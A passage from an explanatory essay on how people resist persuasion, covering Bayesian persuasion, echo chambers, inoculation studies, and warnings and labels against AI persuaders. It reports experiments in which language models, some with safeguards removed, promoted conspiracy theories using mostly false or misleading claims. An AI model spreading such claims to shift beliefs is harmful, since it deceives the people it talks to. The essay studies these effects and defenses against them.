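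The theorem assumes that evidence is free, but listening to a persuader always takes attention. The persuader may also select the evidence. If the judge knows how he selects it, she can allow for that and the theorem still holds. But the numbers in the table are her own estimates, and the theorem guarantees only that she will do better according to those estimates. If she is wrong about how often innocent defendants would produce the same evidence, she can do worse by looking at it than by ignoring it.

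### A prosecutor who cannot lie

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculated how much a persuader can gain from a judge who understands the persuader's strategy. The judge again starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if it reaches at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt. He chooses which witnesses to subpoena and tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly.

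If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty, and only 30 are.

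The judge is right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty ones she convicts and the 40 innocent ones she acquits. She would have done just as well by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this follows from the prosecutor's aim of winning as many convictions as possible. If the defendants he incriminated were more likely to be guilty than the judge requires, he could incriminate a few more innocent ones and still get his convictions.

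If following the investigation takes the judge any effort, she should therefore ignore it and acquit. To get her to listen, the prosecutor has to offer a more informative investigation. The table shows his best investigation for different levels of effort, measured in correct verdicts per 100 cases.

| Cost of attention | Innocent people convicted | All convictions | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts minus cost |
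|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 25 | 55 | 75 | 70 |
| 15 | 15 | 45 | 85 | 70 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

The last column never changes because the prosecutor gives the judge only enough information to keep her listening. But the innocent defendants benefit, as would anyone else who depends on her verdicts. If the cost rises above 30, even the complete truth is not worth her attention, and she acquits everyone.

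A listener who is willing to ignore a persuader can force him to be more honest, but only if she can tell in advance how informative he will be. Regular readers of a newspaper can often tell, while someone deciding whether to open a stranger's message usually can't.

### Listeners who pay partial attention

*Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2025) extends this example to listeners whose attention varies. The listener chooses how much effort to make, which determines the chance that the message gets through. The persuader doesn't know how hard the listener finds it to concentrate or how good the listener's alternatives are. Under fairly general conditions, the persuader's best policy is to report bad news exactly and lump the good news together. A seller following this policy would say exactly how poor each poor product is but describe everything above some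 standard as "good". Like the prosecutor, a persuader using this kind of policy reveals more when listening takes a little effort than when it takes none.

In the same model, people gain least from listening when their alternative is so good or so bad that they are already almost certain what to do. For example, a voter who would switch parties only after learning something extraordinary loses little by skipping a campaign speech.

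More information does not always help the listener. *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* (Bloedel and Segal, 2019) studies people who may take in only part of a message. A persuader who shares their aims keeps messages simple to help them avoid mistakes, while one with different aims adds detail to induce mistakes. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer that seeks revenue by distracting shoppers with detailed information, so that they buy low-quality products more often. On average, these shoppers still do no worse than if they had ignored the retailer, because the model assumes that they know what it is doing and can stop reading.

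Competing persuaders won't necessarily expose each other's omissions. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) finds that competitors do not settle on full information, whether attention takes no effort or a little. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) describes cases in which an additional persuader leaves the listener worse off. If disclosing facts is expensive, each persuader may reveal less when others reveal more.

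### Taking selected evidence at face value

The listeners in these models all understand the persuader's incentives. Suppose instead that a naive judge treats every investigation as the honest test that is right 80% of the time. The prosecutor can then order an investigation so broad that it incriminates everyone. The judge convicts all 100 defendants and is right about only 30, when she would have been right about 70 if she had refused to listen.

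A persuader can also mislead the judge with truthfully reported results. Suppose the prosecutor runs the 80% test twenty times on each defendant, with independent errors, and shows the judge two positive results whenever he has them. If she believes he ran only two tests, her estimate of guilt rises from 30% to 87%. But about 93% of innocent defendants would also produce at least two positive results in twenty tries. If she knew this, she would raise her estimate only to 32% and would acquit.

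A judge who doesn't know how many tests he ran can't make this correction exactly. If she suspects that he could have found two positive results for almost anyone, she loses little by ignoring them.

Naive listeners also count repetition as evidence. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of someone who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes more confident in the headline with each copy.

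### Arguments that one cannot judge

The Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander applies similar reasoning to whole arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to those. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. Since they could not all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

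He now refuses to change his mind about such subjects however good the argument sounds, and calls this "the correct Bayesian action". If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence of whether it is true. In signal detection terms, his d′ for arguments about ancient history is zero. Other people can test themselves the same way, since anyone who has found several incompatible theories in a field compelling has reason to doubt their judgment there.

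Refusing to listen to arguments protects whatever a person already believes, so its value depends on where those beliefs came from. Suppose equally convincing arguments are available on both sides of every question in a field. Someone who always accepts the last argument they heard will be right about half the time, if chance decides which side spoke last. Someone who sticks with their default views will do much better if those views are right 90% of the time, and much worse if they are right only 20% of the time.

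Alexander concedes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work would itself sound weird. He also thinks that people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He mostly limits his own refusal to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

His example of responsible doctors suggests how to limit the damage. They ignore exciting new findings until further studies and reviews have confirmed them. A doctor who does this declines to be persuaded, but others in the profession still examine the evidence and can eventually change the doctor's mind. A patient who ignores all medical evidence because some of it is wrong has no such way to learn.

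### Ignoring evidence against what one knows

Alexander refuses to listen because he doubts his own judgment. A puzzle that Saul Kripke discovered and Gilbert Harman first published in 1973 seems to justify refusing because you are confident you're right. Suppose you know that Arsenal won last night's match because you read it in the *Times*.

1. Since Arsenal won, any evidence that they didn't is misleading.
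2. You should avoid evidence that you know to be misleading.
3. You should therefore avoid any evidence that Arsenal didn't win.

The same reasoning would imply that you should never listen to the case against anything else you know. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once you read in the *Guardian* that Arsenal lost, you no longer know that they won, so you can't dismiss the report as misleading.

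*Fallibility and Dogmatism* (Salow 2024) explains why many philosophers find this reply incomplete. Before you open the *Guardian*, you still know that Arsenal won. Harman has not explained why you shouldn't leave it unopened, or take a pill that prevents you from ever changing your mind.

One answer is that even things we know have some small chance of being false, so free evidence is worth having for the reason Good gave. Salow's answer doesn't rely on such probabilities. People who trust the *Times* normally expect the *Guardian* to report the same result, so they have no reason to fear reading it. If they think it might report a different result, they should ask what they would then be entitled to believe. If the report would be strong enough to undermine their belief, they can't assume that avoiding it would protect a true belief.

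Philosophers still disagree about whether someone who knows something may ignore all evidence against it. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) argues that doing so is not irrational, while *Knowledge And Dogmatism* (2013) argues that knowledge never permits it.

Ignoring such evidence may be rational for people who really do know, but it is a poor rule in practice. People can't reliably tell which of their convictions are knowledge, so they would ignore evidence against whatever they felt sure of. Someone who is sure of 100 things, five of them false, would ignore the evidence that could correct those five.

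Salow allows some exceptions. Avoiding evidence need not be dogmatic if people expect to respond to it irrationally or expect some of it to be false. If someone hands you a newspaper chosen because it disagrees with you, you can reasonably keep your belief after reading it, because that way of choosing papers mostly turns up false reports. These exceptions depend on the listener's abilities or on how the evidence was chosen, not on how sure the listener feels.

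### Bubbles and echo chambers

Groups can also teach their members whom to ignore. Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. An epistemic bubble leaves out relevant voices, often by accident, as when people get their news from friends they chose because they enjoy their company. Members of an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders and trust one another deeply, and to belong they must accept certain core beliefs that support this distrust.

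Hearing the views they have been missing can break people out of a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber. The Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month became more moderate on some topics, so they behaved more like people in a bubble, although the experiment included only viewers willing to switch channels.

Echo chambers can survive exposure to outside views through what the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential preemption. In Nguyen's example, a cult leader teaches that alien ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the cult, and predicts that outsiders will deny it. When they do, the followers dismiss the denial and may trust the leader more for having predicted it. But outsiders would deny the story whether or not it was true, so a careful follower should give the leader almost no credit for the prediction.

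This kind of distrust is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have done well to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine the truth. That distrust would have protected the person's true beliefs, even though the same pattern traps a cult member.

Good intellectual habits don't always protect people from false beliefs. Nguyen imagines a teenager who grew up in an echo chamber and now eagerly seeks out new sources, checks experts' credentials and thinks independently. The teenager is neither lazy nor gullible, but judges all of these sources by beliefs learned at home, and so becomes more confident in the echo chamber's errors.

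*The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) argues that all bubbles and echo chambers are epistemically problematic and that people should try to escape them. An opponent of the Nazis whose neighbors supported the regime is a hard case for this view, since trusting those neighbors more might have been disastrous. But even in that position, someone who distrusts nearly all outsiders has few ways to discover which of their own group's beliefs are wrong.

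### When refusal is defensible

Whether to listen depends on three quantities:

value of listening = (chance of correcting a mistake × benefit) − (chance of causing one × harm) − cost of attention

For Good's ideal reasoner, the benefit from corrected mistakes is always at least as large as the harm from new ones. For real people, the benefit may be much smaller than the harm. Suppose a stranger calls a saver with an hour-long investment pitch. She sees a 1% chance that listening will earn her $5,000 she would otherwise have missed, and a 5% chance that it will lead her to lose $10,000. If her hour is worth $20, listening has an expected value of $50 − $500 − $20, or −$470. Hanging up is reasonable even if she can't say what is wrong with the investment.

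An investor who refuses to hear a sales pitch needs grounds for thinking that it is more likely to mislead her than to help her. Disliking its conclusion is not enough. One good ground is that she would probably have heard the same pitch even if the investment were worthless. Another is that she has fallen for bad pitches before. Both grounds apply equally to a salesperson who shares her politics or religion.

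Refusing to hear an argument is also more rational when someone competent is listening instead. An amateur can safely ignore a new theory of the Bronze Age because historians can examine it, and the amateur will eventually hear if they accept it. A historian of the period has less of an excuse. Refusal is most dangerous when everyone a person trusts is refusing too, because then none of them will notice if the argument is right.

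Nguyen's teenager might believe that all these conditions hold, since the teenager would learn from the echo chamber who is competent and who deceives. As a remedy, Nguyen proposes a "social epistemic reboot", in which people suspend their beliefs about whom to trust and start again by giving everyone a hearing. Members of an echo chamber rarely see a reason to try this.

Derek Black, raised by a neo-Nazi father to lead the movement, went through something like this after going to college. Most students shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust. Black then spent years rebuilding a worldview and became an outspoken opponent of Nazism. People who refuse to hear most outsiders are therefore safer if they keep listening to at least a few they have come to know and trust.

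## Warnings and inoculation

People who listen to a persuader can still reject the message. Defenses at this stage are meant to reduce acceptance, not exposure. Some are ordinary habits of doubt that people bring to any conversation, and others are lessons, warnings or labels that someone else provides.

### Are people gullible?

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier think people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. In a 2010 paper with several colleagues, they used the term epistemic vigilance for the checks listeners make on what others tell them. They argue that if listeners had usually lost by listening, they would have evolved to stop, and human communication would not have survived. People must therefore have some protection against deception. They consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, compare each claim with what they already believe, and want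 a good argument for any claim that doesn't fit.

On this view, an AI persuader should do better when it argues for something true, because the best evidence is on its side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of these theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0-to-100 scale, and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

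| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

The AI raised belief about as readily as it lowered it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. Most of Grok's and Gemini's claims were false, but they still moved people by 16 to 21 points. Participants do not seem to have noticed much wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the model that promoted the theory and the model that argued against it as about equally unbiased.

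Instructing the model to be accurate cut the increase in belief it produced when promoting the theory by roughly two thirds. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. In the rest, it still raised belief, partly by picking true facts that suggest a false conclusion, which a listener would not catch by checking every fact.

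A newer model, GPT-5.2, resisted without any such instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. This protection came from the model rather than from people's vigilance, so a persuader can avoid it by using a different model.

Defenders of Sperber and Mercier could reply that the experiments tested vigilance where it is weakest, because people who are undecided about a theory have few firm beliefs to compare its claims with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives this reply some support. AI persuaders won people over in 81% of conversations when they argued for the true answer and in 71% when they argued for a false one. In the first trials, where people started out 90% confident on average, the rates were 82% for true answers and 60% for false ones. In the final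 trials, where confidence averaged 47%, they were 81% and 78%.

Even the confident participants filtered poorly. They resisted 40% of the arguments for false answers and 18% of those for true ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.66.

People were more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed privately. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only about 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. People who pass on a false story risk their reputation, and this may make them more vigilant.

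False beliefs from these conversations were also easy to correct. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior, 99% sure after talking to the AI, and 10% sure after a second conversation that rebutted the first. In the first experiment, belief ended about 6 points below where it started. But the researchers knew exactly who had heard which false claims and corrected them immediately, which hardly anyone can do outside an experiment.

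### Preparing people in advance

Since corrections often come late or not at all, psychologists have tried to prepare people beforehand. William McGuire proposed in 1961 that this might work like vaccination, in which a weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies. He experimented with beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students easily gave these up when they read an attack on them, presumably because they had never had to defend them. Students who had first read some weak objections, each with a rebuttal, held on to their beliefs better than students who had read only arguments in favor.

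Inoculation has two parts. The first is a warning that someone will try to change your mind, which makes you feel threatened and gives you a reason to prepare a defense. The second is a set of objections to your view, presented with refutations that show you how to argue back. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, who found that the protection extends to arguments the inoculation never mentioned.

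In an experiment reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) showed people a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Estimates of the share of scientists who agree fell from 84% to 80% among people who had not been inoculated, and rose from 85% to 92% among those who had first read an inoculation message about such tactics.

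A warning about a specific false story protects people against that story only, and someone has to know in advance what the story will be. Most recent work therefore teaches people to recognize techniques that many false stories share. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn six common tricks by spreading misinformation in a simulated social network. Short videos each teach one technique, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. The videos use harmless examples, including a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*, so that viewers don't feel their politics are under attack.

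### The YouTube experiment

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) reported the best-known field test of these videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They first tested five videos in laboratory-style experiments with 6,464 people, who then rated invented social media posts. The videos made people better at recognizing the techniques, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, and had smaller effects on which posts people trusted and were willing to share.

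The researchers then worked with Google's Jigsaw unit to run two of the videos as ads on YouTube. Within a day, YouTube showed some viewers a headline such as "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem" and asked which technique it contained. Across 22,632 answers, viewers of the videos recognized the technique about 5% more often than a comparison group. The effect size was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest worth caring about.

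Each view cost about 5 cents. An effect of 0.09 means at most 4.5 additional correct answers per 100 people, so the YouTube advertising cost at least $1.10 for each additional person who could name the technique a day later. That is cheap if the skill makes people harder to mislead, but the experiment did not test this. Every test headline contained a manipulation technique, so the experiment could measure how often people recognized a technique, but not how often they saw one that wasn't there. People who had just watched a video about false dichotomies might have been quicker to see them in any headline.

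The campaign also had trouble getting people to watch its messages, as persuaders do. YouTube showed the videos to about 5.4 million people, and about 967,000 (18%) watched for at least 30 seconds. People who skip or block advertisements also miss public-service messages.

Reach was even lower on Twitter. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 users with either an inoculation video or an unrelated one, and found no meaningful change in what they posted. But only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen a video, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the inoculation video works on people who watch it.

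Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* by making sure that people saw the video. In four experiments, 3,832 participants scrolled through a simulated feed, and about half watched the video on emotional manipulation partway through. It clearly reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts written to test that one lesson. When the researchers added posts with other techniques or used real tweets, they found no reliable effect on sharing. Emotional language in a real tweet is not always manipulative, so participants may sometimes have been right to ignore the lesson there. But the mixed feed of invented posts contained clear examples of manipulation, and people kept sharing them.

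In an earlier British experiment with more encouraging results, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people real misinformation on a simulated platform and found that inoculation reduced how much they engaged with it (*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*).

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Suppose a player rejects 70 of 100 false headlines before a game and 80 afterwards. If the player also rejects 42 of 100 true headlines afterwards, up from 30, d′ stays at about 1.05, and the game has made the player stricter without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

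Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five earlier studies of the inoculation games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. Their method separates the ability to tell true news from false and the general tendency to call news false. When the true and false items were comparable, players became more inclined to call any news false but no better at telling the two apart. The researchers consider this potentially harmful, since someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may do more damage than someone who believes that 5G towers cause COVID-19.

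Several inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from real information without making them more suspicious overall. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, had similar results. Inoculated people rated misinformation 0.36 standard deviations less credible and real information 0.20 more credible.

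The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the reply impressive but not decisive. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, he points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as test items with unrealistically clear signs of falsehood, adding more of them won't correct it. He also notes that an independent team collected its own data in 2024 and found that participants became more skeptical but no better at telling true from false.

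*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also contradicts the reply. It pooled the individual answers of 30,530 people in 30 experiments and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter about what they judged true, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it. People apparently have some ability that they don't bother to use, which fits Sperber and Mercier's view better than the idea that they lack it.

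The choice of test items could explain much of the conflict. Someone who learns to spot emotional language will get better at separating posts written to contain it from posts written to avoid it. This helps with real news only if dishonest writers use such language more than honest ones do. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation about accuracy improved people's judgment of only one of four kinds of climate statement, false claims in favor of delaying climate action, and only slightly.

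Against an AI persuader that calmly lists facts, a lesson on outrage and scapegoating gives people little to look for.

### How long it lasts

The effect of inoculation fades, as the effect of persuasion does. In the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues, the difference between inoculated people and the control group was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among people who read the message again after the first week or so, it was 0.48 on day 29. The effect of *Bad News* was about as strong at first, at 0.78, but nine days later it had fallen to 0.24, and that remaining effect could be due to chance.

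Evidence conflicts on how long the effects of inoculation videos last. Maertens and colleagues found that the effects can last a month, while Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues cite research in which the effect of a video about emotional manipulation faded within 48 hours.

People who remembered more of the inoculation stayed better protected. Repeating the climate message improved memory of it but did not make people more motivated to defend themselves. This suggests that inoculation wears off mainly because people forget what they learned, and that short reminders could help.

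### A short warning about AI

A warning alone takes much less effort than a game or a course. The theory behind it is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them, and they respond differently to a message when they recognize it as an attempt to persuade them. A shopper who hears that a jacket looks wonderful takes the remark differently if she knows the speaker works on commission. In the 1970s, psychologists had already studied forewarning, which means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them.

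In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning against chatbots in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The four-sentence warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

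In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The researchers averaged the answers to four questions about housing with a choice of which of two charities should receive $100. The warning reduced movement on this scale by 1.8 points.

In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political issues, such as gun sales or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. One group saw the same general warning. Another also learned which side the model would take, for example that "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" with a statement about traditional family ties. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, with no significant difference between them. Both estimates have margins of error of more than three points. Naming the direction might add little because people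 can usually tell which side a chatbot is on after its first reply.

Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. This is a large effect for a four-sentence warning. They report that they have run no other studies of such warnings with political topics, so they have not left out any failures.

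The figure of one half is less certain than its margin of error suggests. When the researchers pooled the results in points, warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points. Attitudes in the control groups moved by 8.4 points on average, so the reduction is only about a quarter. The two methods weight the experiments differently, and there were only two experiments. The true share may be larger, because the AI mostly argued against people's starting positions, and people with strong opinions tend to give somewhat milder answers when asked again, even without persuasion. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not have been persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part.

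Trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This is good news, since people who stopped trusting AI would also lose its help. But it doesn't show that the warning improved discrimination, because someone could keep their general trust in AI and still discount everything it said in that conversation. The experiments also could not test whether people rejected bad arguments more than good ones, because the topics were political disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how warnings affect persuasion that benefits people. One test would be to show the warning before a chatbot tries to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. If belief in the theory then fell by only half as much as usual, the warning would have a high false-alarm rate.

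A longer lesson may have a more selective effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise made them harder for AI to persuade without lowering their trust in AI, and they took a more positive view of ethical recommendations. It also improved their knowledge of AI, but people who knew more were not measurably harder to persuade, so it is unclear why the exercise worked.

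### Why labels do less

Lawmakers have mostly favored labeling AI-generated content instead. The European Union's AI Act requires such labels in some cases, and two American bills from 2023 would have done the same, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, yet the shift in their group differed by only 0.1 points from the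 shift among people who saw no label. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so a label that halved persuasion would have been easy to detect.

Some earlier studies did find a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label, especially compared with arguments from a human expert. But people's ratings of a message don't always match how much it changes their views, and Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in views.

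Knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. Geoff Tomaino describes experiments he ran with a colleague in *From People to Prompts* (2026). Participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and some to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

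Tomaino's explanation is that people argue partly to change the other side's mind, and they don't think a chatbot has a mind to change. Many participants in his pilot studies described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded. But by not arguing, participants also gave up a defense, since people who look for objections may find good ones. Readers of a single message have nobody to argue with, which may be why authorship made no difference to participants in the study by Gallegos and colleagues. The effect also may not appear on every topic. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that AI lowers belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognize it as AI.

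A label such as "An AI wrote this" gives people no reason to expect bias, and many people see a computer as more neutral than a person. The label in Gallegos and colleagues' study even described the AI as an expert. A warning such as "This AI may be trying to persuade you" alerts people to a possible motive and tells them to watch for facts that support only one side. Under the persuasion knowledge model, only the warning should make people resist.

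This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The label experiment used a single message in 2024, and the warning experiments used conversations with newer models, so the difference in results could have other causes. To test the explanation, researchers could randomly assign people to see a label, a warning, both or neither before the same conversation.

### Who would show the warning?

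In the experiments, the researchers wrote the warning and showed it to people just before the chat. Outside an experiment, the persuader controls what people see first and does not want to warn them. A law could require campaigns to show a warning, and because the general wording worked about as well as the specific one, regulators could require the same text from everyone. A foreign group running an open model on its own computers would ignore such a law. Sponsorship disclosure laws face similar problems, which a later section discusses.

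An AI company could show the warning in its own app. This would reach people whose chatbot is slipping political arguments into conversations about other topics, provided that the company itself is not the persuader. It would not reach voters who get a text message from a campaign that pays to use the company's model. For them, the warning would have to come from their phone or from a second AI that reads their messages.

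Schools and public campaigns could warn people in advance, but people would have to remember the warning when they need it. If a fifth of the people who talk to an AI persuader remember the warning, and it halves the persuader's effect on them, total persuasion falls by only 10%.

Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes right after the conversation and report no follow-up, so it is unknown how long a single warning works. A warning before every chat would keep people from forgetting, but if one conversation in a thousand involves an attempt at persuasion, they would see 999 unnecessary warnings for each useful one. They would probably learn to overlook the warning, as they learned to overlook banner advertisements. Those who kept heeding it would discount a great deal of honest advice.

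Researchers could measure this with a longer experiment like Kalla's, in which people used a chatbot for eight weeks before an AI openly tried to persuade them. Half the participants would see the warning every time they opened the chatbot, and the rest would first see it just before the final conversation. If the first group resisted less, repetition would have weakened the warning's effect.

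## Personal filters against adaptive, high-volume persuasion

Most experiments on personal filters test people against a single message, video or conversation. AI persuaders can send far more messages than human writers and revise the ones that fail. A filter that works well now may therefore stop working even if its user does nothing differently.

### Ten times as many messages

Suppose someone receives 100 unwanted messages a month and their filter stops 90% of them, so 10 get through. If persuaders start sending 1,000 a month, the same filter lets 100 through. It would have to stop 99% to get back to 10.

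People can reach 99% just by becoming more suspicious, but they lose wanted messages. If discrimination stays at d′ = 2, the false-alarm rate F follows from the hit rate:

- Stopping 90%: z(F) = 1.28 − 2 = −0.72, so F = 24%
- Stopping 99%: z(F) = 2.33 − 2 = 0.33, so F = 63%

This person used to see about 760 of their 1,000 wanted messages and now sees about 370. The table shows the share of wanted messages a person loses if they let only 10 unwanted ones through.

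| Unwanted messages sent | Hit rate needed | Wanted messages lost, d′ = 3 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 4% | 24% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 25% | 63% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 54% | 86% | 98% |

The person would need to raise d′ from 2 to about 3 to handle a tenfold increase without more false alarms. Even 2 is a generous assumption, since confident participants reached only about 0.66 in the experiment where AI argued for true and false answers.

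Blocking most wanted messages can be a reasonable response to a large increase in unwanted ones. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for a filter depends on how common unwanted messages are. If the filter's threshold was originally the best one, and each kind of mistake does as much harm as before, a tenfold increase in unwanted messages should move the threshold by ln(10) ÷ d′, or 1.15 standard deviations. The filter would then block 67% of wanted messages, slightly more than in the table.

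### Attention stays the same

This arithmetic assumes that people look at everything their filter lets through. But reading time is limited, so extra messages also compete with one another. The key quantity is then the share of attention that AI persuaders win.

Suppose the same person keeps the original filter and reads 50 of the messages that pass, chosen at random.

| Unwanted messages sent | Unwanted messages that pass | Unwanted messages among the 50 read |
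|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 46 |

If a person's attention is fixed, a thousandfold increase in persuasive messages raises exposure to them only about 72-fold. But the first tenfold increase still raises it ninefold, because the new messages mostly displace messages the person wants. Fixed attention greatly limits what persuaders gain from sending more messages only when they already hold much of that attention.

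The argument is stronger for people who don't read at random. Someone who gets their news from two newspapers reads the same two however many fake sites appear. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, by Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues, predicts that habits like this will persist and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. It predicts larger effects where AI lets groups with few resources produce propaganda and monitor people, and where governments that control AI development may build their own narratives into it.

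The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* likewise argues that flooding is a concern mainly when people are unsure whom to trust and lack control over what they see. It notes that people still often turn to mainstream media, even where they have little trust in it.

An older influence campaign supports this view. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper takes this as a sign that human-run operations were slow and expensive. But if the same small group would have seen most of any additional posts, writing them faster would not have helped the campaign much.

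Fixed attention protects people best where they choose their sources. It protects them less in an inbox, a comment section or a page of search results, where strangers can add material without permission.

### Testing many versions

A persuader can also make messages harder to filter by making them look more like wanted ones. If this lowers d′ from 2 to 1, a filter that still loses 24% of wanted messages stops only 61% of unwanted ones. Nearly four times as many unwanted messages then get through, even though the persuader sends no more than before.

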